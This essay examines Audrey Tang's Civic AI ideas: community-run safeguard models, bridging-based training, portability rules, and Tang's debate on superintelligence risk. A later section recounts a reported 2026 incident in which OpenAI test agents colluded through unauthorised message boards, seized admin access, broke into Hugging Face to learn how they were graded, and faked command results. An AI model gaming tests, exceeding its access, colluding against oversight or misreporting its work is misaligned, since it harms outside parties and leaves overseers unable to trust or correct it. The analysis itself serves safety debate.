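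OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard uses the first method. OpenAI developed it with ROOST, an open-source safety group that Tang works with. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and a piece of text, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Users can change the rule by editing the policy. Tang calls this "Bring Your Own Policy" and runs the model on a laptop in airplane mode.

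The care home could use it to check the kami's draft answers against the written agreement. The home would control the policy, the computer and what happens after a verdict, but not how the model had learned to interpret policies. OpenAI developed the method by rewarding a model for matching experts' judgments, and decided which judgments were correct. The model may also have its own biases. ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* describes a hackathon project that gave the model controversial statements without a policy, to see which it would label "good".

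OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well the two versions follow policies. The test applied several policies to each text and counted a result as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, then a leading general model. Most single verdicts could still be right under such a strict test, but a home with a dozen rules would see mistakes. OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can misstate the policy, so reading it is not a reliable way to audit its verdicts. The company recommends the model only for classifying text, not as a chatbot.

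### Rewarding a model for bridging

Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) uses the second method and changes the model itself. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed RLCF for AI systems that write Community Notes. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X.

People with differing views rate many notes. A reward model learns from those ratings to predict how each kind of rater would judge a new note. For every draft, the system simulates those ratings and uses the bridging formula to estimate i(note), the approval that shared viewpoint doesn't explain. Training then makes drafts with a high i(note) more likely. In the earlier example with 100 raters, a reward based on average approval would favour note A (0.80 to 0.75), while RLCF would favour note B (0.45 to 0.20).

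Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write false notes that persuade both sides. It could also settle into a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest an extra reward for novelty. They would leave the decision to publish with human raters. RLCF also needs a great many ratings from people who disagree in known ways. X has these ratings but a care home doesn't, so the method suits large platforms better than a kami.

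The best results so far concern AI-written notes in general rather than RLCF. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer on X for three months. This pipeline of prompts, searches and quality filters posted 1,614 notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The advantage was almost as large on the left but only about 0.01 on the right, which is a poor result for a method that needs approval from both sides. X's system classed 13% of the AI notes as helpful enough to show, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. When they counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

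R Street's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* is more favourable, reporting that AI notes made up 7.4% of all notes written but 13.9% of those shown. Raters' most common complaint was that the AI notes were unnecessary. Neither study measures what RLCF would add. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a system trained by "RLCF", but its feedback comes from citations, so it rewards popularity among scientists and is unrelated to bridging.

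### Do communities need their own models?

Tang's case for local tuning rests partly on the 2023 assemblies in Taipei and Tainan. National Chengchi University, which helped organise them, dates them to 26 August and 2 September. Tang says that people discussed generative AI online for a month, and that the organisers then invited those who had raised very good points to meet for a day. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* adds that the ministry invited "relevant stakeholders". The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* lists shared concerns, including whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves.

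Tang is the only source for the claim that the two cities produced different specifications. Even if they did, the organisers picked the participants, so the difference might reflect who took part rather than how the cities differ. Tang also says that developers "can train" new models on the results, which does not mean that anyone has.

Language is a better reason for communities to run their own models. Tang said that Taiwan's AI evaluation centre would work with the country's national languages, which by law include the Indigenous ones. That was a plan, and it doesn't show how well any model handles Amis or Atayal. But models can do worse in some languages than in others. On a knowledge test in OpenAI's report, the larger safeguard model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba at its highest setting. How well models reflect people's values may vary too. Tang reproduces a chart from the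 preprint *Which Humans?* in which GPT's answers match people's values less well the further a country's culture is from that of the United States.

Weval, a website of the Collective Intelligence Project, with which Tang works, is meant to find such failures one by one. Communities use it to write their own tests for AI models, which anyone can then run on each new model. In the podcast, Tang gives the examples of Sri Lankans listing what a chatbot should know about their country and people with psychosis testing whether it makes their illness worse. Weval seems the most useful of Tang's local tools because it needs no local model, though the account of how well it works is Tang's own. A laboratory also needs a reason to care about the score, such as a government that won't buy a model that fails.

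In the AI Now interview, Tang argues that a country with its own servers still lacks "the sovereignty of alignment" if Silicon Valley or Beijing controls the values of the model on them. This is a claim about who ought to decide a model's values, so test scores can't settle it. It also sets a high standard, because a village that tunes an American or Chinese open model controls only the last stage of its training.

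### Rules that let people leave

Tang doesn't expect large companies to support any of this out of goodwill. Tang says in the podcast that a company listens to its users while its platform is small, and stops once most people are on it and can't easily leave. Phone companies' customers once found it similarly hard to leave, until regulators made the companies let people keep their numbers when they switched.

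Utah's Digital Choice Act gives social media users a similar right to take their network of contacts to another platform. When Tang described the act in September 2025, it was due to take effect the following July, so by December 2026 it could have been in force for at most five months, which is too short to show whether people switch. In Taiwan, a petition for "digital migration freedom" between platforms had 3,662 signatures in June 2026, according to Huang and Tang (2026).

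Tang wants users who switch AI providers to take with them their data and a record of the promises their old provider made and perhaps broke. Moving a list of friends to another social network is fairly simple, but training that changes one model's parameters doesn't carry over to a different model. Written rules, source documents and tests do carry over, so a community that expects to change providers should put most of its effort into those.

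### What could go wrong

Small models know less than large ones, but Tang argues that narrow models invent far fewer facts and are easier to audit and steer. The safeguard model partly supports this, since its smaller version matched GPT-5-thinking at applying policies. But on short factual questions without web access, that version gave wrong answers 90% of the time, compared with 91% before OpenAI specialised it. A kami that answers only from supplied documents could avoid much of this, but the accuracy would then come from the documents rather than from the model being narrow. *Inside the Kami* also cites a theorem that no single algorithm is best at every class of problem. However, large general models exploit the many things real problems have in common, so the theorem is little help in choosing a model for a care home.

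A locally trained model also inherits the base model's faults, and the training can add new ones. OpenAI tested whether users could trick its models into producing a phrase that the developer had banned. The smaller model resisted 66% of the time before the safeguard training and 44% afterwards. Tang's answer is to make the model replaceable. The community keeps the memory, sources and rules, so Tang says that no provider can hold the community hostage. Replacing the model works for a fault in one company's model, but not for one that most models share, such as poor Yoruba skills.

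Communities can do harm too. A village council could write a policy that flags criticism of the council, and gpt-oss-safeguard would apply it. *Inside the Kami* concedes that good design can't prevent capture, and that the same system can serve a democracy, a monopoly or an authoritarian state. Tang's safeguards are the right to leave and partial anonymity, which lets people prove they belong to a group and report a harm without giving their names. Both help on a large platform, but in a care home with 40 residents, everyone would guess who had complained, and few could move out.

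Tang accepts that open weights also make malicious use easier, which puts people outside the community at risk, and replies that community assistants with checks by citizens would protect people whom other systems overlook. But those checks cover only the community's own copy. An attacker can download the same weights and train away the refusals, and the developer can't recall them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it relied on an earlier worst-case study of the base models, reasoning that it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. Tang calls for evaluation before release where mistakes are irreversible. This applies most strongly to open weights, and it would sometimes mean withholding a model that communities want. A care-home kami can work with a much weaker model than an attacker would choose, so governments could restrict the strongest weights and still allow communities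 to run kami. They would have to keep revising the limit as small models improve.

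## Superintelligence and the dispute with technical alignment

Even if governments restricted the strongest open-weight models, laboratories could keep training stronger models in private. Technical alignment researchers worry most about those private models, and Tang shares much of their worry. In 2023 Tang signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

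Tang stood by the statement in a January 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks that people will probably lose control of superintelligent AI. Tang agrees with Shapira that recursive self-improvement is plausible, even in the very fast form Shapira calls "foom", and that a data centre the size of a city block could soon outdo everyone alive in 2025 put together. Tang identifies as a "foomer bloomer", meaning someone who expects a takeoff and thinks it can go well.

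Tang and Green don't offer Civic AI as a solution to the control problem. It governs "the rooms where deployed systems already act", such as care homes and councils. A model that escaped its developer during testing could do its damage before it reached any of those places.

### Two meanings of superintelligence

Tang often says that "we, the people" are already the superintelligence. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Tang said that the superintelligence we need is the untapped potential of human collaboration. This is weak as a forecast about ability, and Tang and Green no longer defend it as one. They concede that a citizens' assembly doesn't equal a machine superintelligence, but claim that people with good tools and institutions produce an accountable intelligence that no central system can legitimately replace. That claim would hold even if the machine were much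 cleverer, but it offers no protection from a machine that ignores legitimacy. In the debate, Tang went further and predicted that people working with AI would grow wise enough to keep up, but the Taiwanese assemblies provide no evidence of this.

Tang opposes a single all-powerful system, first because if AI runs thousands of times faster than people, people can't step in before a mistake spreads. Shapira suggested telling the AI not to let humanity go extinct. Tang replied that a system maximising the chance of survival would sacrifice anything important that nobody had thought to list. A fixed rule does no better, because the AI interprets it. Even if every AI served its owner perfectly, the owners could use their AIs against one another. Tang would therefore build many bounded systems, the kami, which follow shared rules and leave each problem to the most local one able to handle it.

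Technical alignment researchers would accept the first two points, which are standard in their field. The difficulty is enforcement, because shared rules restrain a system only while something can stop it from breaking them. Tang doesn't explain in the talk how a federation of kami would stop a member that became far more capable than the rest.

### If there is no second attempt

Shapira would not object to most of Tang's programme if the world had a century to get it right. But people improve institutions by trial and error, he argues, and a rapid takeoff may leave no time for that. In his example, a company leaves a model called Claude 8 alone for a week and comes back to find Claude 90. By then it would be too late to prepare anything more. He adds that five years after COVID-19 began, the United States still hadn't settled how it would speed up the next vaccine.

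Tang expects smaller failures to come before any fatal one. SARS hit Taiwan hard, and the country started preparing for the next epidemic right away, which Tang credits in part for its seven reported COVID deaths in 2020. But early failures only help if people keep control through them and if they resemble the fatal one. A system that behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower people gives them no useful practice.

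Defence by local AI doesn't require control of the attacking system. Taiwan's scam scanner already works this way, according to Tang. The public reports new kinds of scam, and software recognises the repeats, asks the celebrity concerned whether the advertisement is genuine and gets fakes taken down. Shapira compares such defences to wearing a hard hat in a nuclear war. They require defenders whose AI is loyal and roughly as capable as the attacker's.

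Tang's third reply, that AI should be steered towards defence, assumes that people can control it. Tang accepts that Claude 90 could design world-destroying nanobots, but asks why anyone would tell it to. Tang says that if it were directed at defence, it would give us software that nobody can hack. This is a good answer to fears of misuse, but it doesn't address Shapira's fear that nobody will be able to direct the system at all.

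Tang also borrows an argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says that crops domesticated farmers even though crops are far slower. Shapira answers that farmers greatly changed the apple and may one day make apples without trees. Crops also survived because people wanted to eat them, so the comparison holds only if AI wants something from us.

Politicians get no credit for a disaster that doesn't happen, so Tang prefers measures that bring benefits every year, such as lower polarisation, and would avert extinction "as a side effect". This approach may well sustain funding, but it prevents extinction only if the popular measures also keep an advanced model under control.

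### The break-in of July 2026

Six months after the debate, a smaller failure actually occurred among agents at OpenAI. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the nonprofit, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI had set agents to attack software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, or "flag", as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be beaten that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

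In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) wrote in September that a model had broken out "to get at the answers", that hundreds of agents colluded, and that not one tried to notify a human. Tang is right about the collusion but mostly wrong about the motive, though that motive matches OpenAI's first account, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised in July. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate any flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly expected a grader to read their records and disqualify them. METR had published these findings almost three weeks before Tang's essay. They support Tang's remark in Tokyo that the agents were chasing a score, but not the later story about immortality.

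Tang cites no source for the claim that no agent tried to alert a human. The claim would be hard to establish because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, according to its reasoning quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

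Tang also wrote that the cheating surfaced only when it harmed an outside company, but OpenAI had earlier warnings. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, notes in a summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the repository. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic took the repository offline, and OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some tests, closed the route to administrator access and switched to a clean copy. It approved a restart on 7 July. The next day agents had a new message board running, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

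This counts against Tang's argument about small failures. OpenAI had one, investigated it, fixed part of the problem, and had a much worse one within a week. But the damage was survivable, Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and outsiders could study what had happened. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, another investigator calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

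The incident also bears on Tang's preference for many systems over one. In SayIt's *Has AI gone critical* (2026), a column from late July, Tang proposed an exam hall with more than one candidate and more than one invigilator. The incident involved many agents, and their cooperation made the attack possible. METR believes that together they reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, so they were not the diverse society Tang has in mind, but adding agents does not by itself make a system safer.

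In the debate, Tang drew comfort from a DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025), as evidence that general AI is emerging from the interaction of many agents and that all of humanity will take off together. The paper presents the many-agent route only as a neglected hypothesis, and treats it as a danger. It proposes confining agents to controlled markets, with audits, reputations and human oversight. It doesn't predict that humanity will rise along with the agents, and the July break-in looks much more like the danger it describes than the shared takeoff Tang hopes for.

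### Who does the reflecting

Even if humans keep control of a superintelligence, somebody still has to decide what it should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose outlook Shapira shares, proposed coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and acts where those wishes agree. Shapira sees nothing wrong with installing the result from the top down once someone has found it. Tang prefers "coherent blended volition", in which communities take part in the change.

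Tang objects to the sudden jump. Simulated copies of everyone might deliberate for billions of simulated years in five minutes of real time, then produce a complete morality that living people would find alien. With blending, people could object at each step, so a mistake in the AI's reasoning wouldn't immediately become policy.

An answer that seems alien to people may still be right. A slave-owning society might have found abolition just as strange, and a process that moved only as fast as its free members changed their minds would have prolonged slavery. Extrapolation is meant to get past such prejudices, which blending takes as part of its starting point.

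The two proposals also pose different engineering problems. Extrapolation requires an AI that models people's considered wishes correctly, possibly at the first attempt. Blending requires an AI that waits years for slow participants when it could act at once, and doesn't steer their opinions in the meantime. Neither removes the need to solve the control problem. Shapira said he had no strong preference between them, provided there was time.

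### A probability that is "not a number"

Shapira asks every guest for a probability of doom, and Tang's answer is "not a number". Tang defines risk as capability divided by visibility, where visibility means how well people can inspect and interpret a model. Capability is increasing, and Tang thinks visibility into today's models is close to zero, so calculating the risk is like dividing by zero.

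Taken literally, Tang's formula for risk gives reason for alarm, because the risk grows without limit as visibility approaches zero. If capability is 10, the risk is 10 at a visibility of 1, 100 at 0.1, and 1,000 at 0.01, though these figures aren't probabilities.

Tang also put the point in terms of probability, describing a flat distribution from 0 to 100% whose mean of 50% is "cosmetic". Let p be the unknown chance of doom. If every value of p is equally likely, the overall chance is the average:

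∫₀¹ p dp = ½

The flat distribution gives the same overall risk as certainty that the chance is exactly 50%. Tang declined to say whether the chance is above 1%, but the flat distribution implies a 99% probability that it is.

The spread does affect how much it is worth to find out more. Suppose a precaution would halve p, the chance of doom, and everything at stake has a value of 1. People can act now, for an average gain of ½ × ½ minus the cost, or first measure p perfectly and take the precaution only when p is more than twice the cost.

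| Cost of the precaution | Average gain from acting now | Average gain from measuring first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

For the less burdensome precaution, perfect knowledge adds only 0.01, so people should act now unless measuring takes almost no resources and almost no time. Measurement makes much more difference for the more burdensome precaution, which is the best argument for Tang's insistence that mitigating starts with measuring. That argument applies far more to a general halt than to modest safeguards.

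Tang might mean something stronger, that no distribution fits at all, in which case there would be no average to work with. A common rule for such cases is to guard against the worst outcome. Here that is extinction, so the rule wouldn't favour waiting either.

Tang also refuses because belief in doom can be self-fulfilling if people give up. Shapira thinks alarm is at least as likely to make people act as to make them give up, and Tang agreed that hope requires some fear.

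### A model that people can see into

Tang wants to make AI models easier to inspect by replacing the transformer, the design behind today's leading models. A transformer uses attention to compare each piece of a text with the others, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Older recurrent networks processed text in order and kept a fixed-size summary of what came before. Tang says these were much easier to inspect and steer, and suggests returning to something like them, perhaps the Power Retention networks of the company Manifest AI. Tang calls the result a glass horse, as opposed to a wooden Trojan horse.

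A fixed size limits how much there is to inspect, but researchers would still have to work out what the numbers mean. Tang offers no case in which researchers found a hidden goal in a recurrent model that they would have missed in a transformer. The older networks were also far less capable, which may be part of why they seemed easier to follow.

Tang saw about a fifty-fifty chance that within two years a leading model would not use a transformer, citing a public bet between the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle. The bet closes on 1 January 2027 and depends on whether a transformer-like model still leads most language benchmarks. It concerns only performance, so Rush, who bet against transformers, could win even if the new model is just as hard to interpret.

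The July incident suggests that the volume of agents' reasoning can be an obstacle, as well as the inside of a single model. METR had about 1,300 records in which agents reasoned in more or less readable English, but it couldn't read them all. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Reasoning in text is valuable, though, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion lists a switch to recurrent internal reasoning among the ways people might lose it. A recurrent model can still write out its reasoning, so Tang's proposal wouldn't have to cause that loss, but developers would need to prevent it.

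### From a stop button to the Montreal Protocol

In January, Shapira asked Tang to back an off switch, built into AI chips, that the leading countries could vote to use. Tang compared this to a stop button for refrigeration, proposed when people first suspected that refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer. Tang found it defensible but unlikely to happen, and wanted better measurement and a working substitute first. Yet earlier in the same debate, Tang had praised the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out those refrigerants, for setting a deadline before replacements were available. These two accounts of the ozone case support opposite conclusions about whether to wait for a safer kind of AI.

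By September, Tang was closer to the deadline version. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, had warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about it. Tang's essay does address what to do. Tang argues that voluntary promises fail because whoever stops first lets a rival pull ahead, and that firms changed refrigerants only once the protocol had set a date. Tang also points to an open letter from more than 1,000 laboratory employees (about 1,337, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark) who want the American government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI.

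The essay doesn't specify what the rules would phase out, or when. *BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (Tang, 2026), from a week later, gives more detail. Tang would let useful and well-understood tools such as translation speed up, and would move computing power out of "unknown territory" and into areas known to be safe. Tang says this doesn't mean everything has to slow down, but for the most advanced general models, this approach would work much like a pause. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants an outright ban. Tang's concern is whether society's ability to check AI keeps pace, so Tang would presumably let the work resume once it did.

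The refrigerant analogy fails in some respects. Scientists could name the chemicals that did the harm, and a fridge with a different refrigerant still keeps food cold. Nobody has an equally clear test for a dangerous AI model, and a set of narrow tools can't do everything a general model does, so countries would have more reason to cheat. Shapira also objected in January that ozone loss would have taken decades to become deadly, while many AI experts talk about a few years.

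Until there are rules, Tang recommends using small models for everyday tasks, ideally ones that run offline on a phone, and keeping the freedom to switch. Tang also wants more than one person present wherever AI works, for example in a group chat where the AI explains its decisions and anyone can call a pause. These are sensible habits for an office, but they wouldn't have affected the July incident. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so no customer could have refused it. OpenAI was also running tens of thousands of agents, far more than a few people in a chat could follow. An AI's own account isn't always reliable either, and METR found that agents had faked the result of at least one command in about 7% of the records.

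Outside inspectors can examine models that customers never see. Tang notes that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep external evaluators permanently on site, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman soon followed. Such a promise can still let the company limit the inspection. For METR's visit, OpenAI agreed the questions in advance, chose the dates that the investigators could cover and could redact non-public information from their report. An international agreement could give inspectors the right to choose their own questions and to return even if the company objected.
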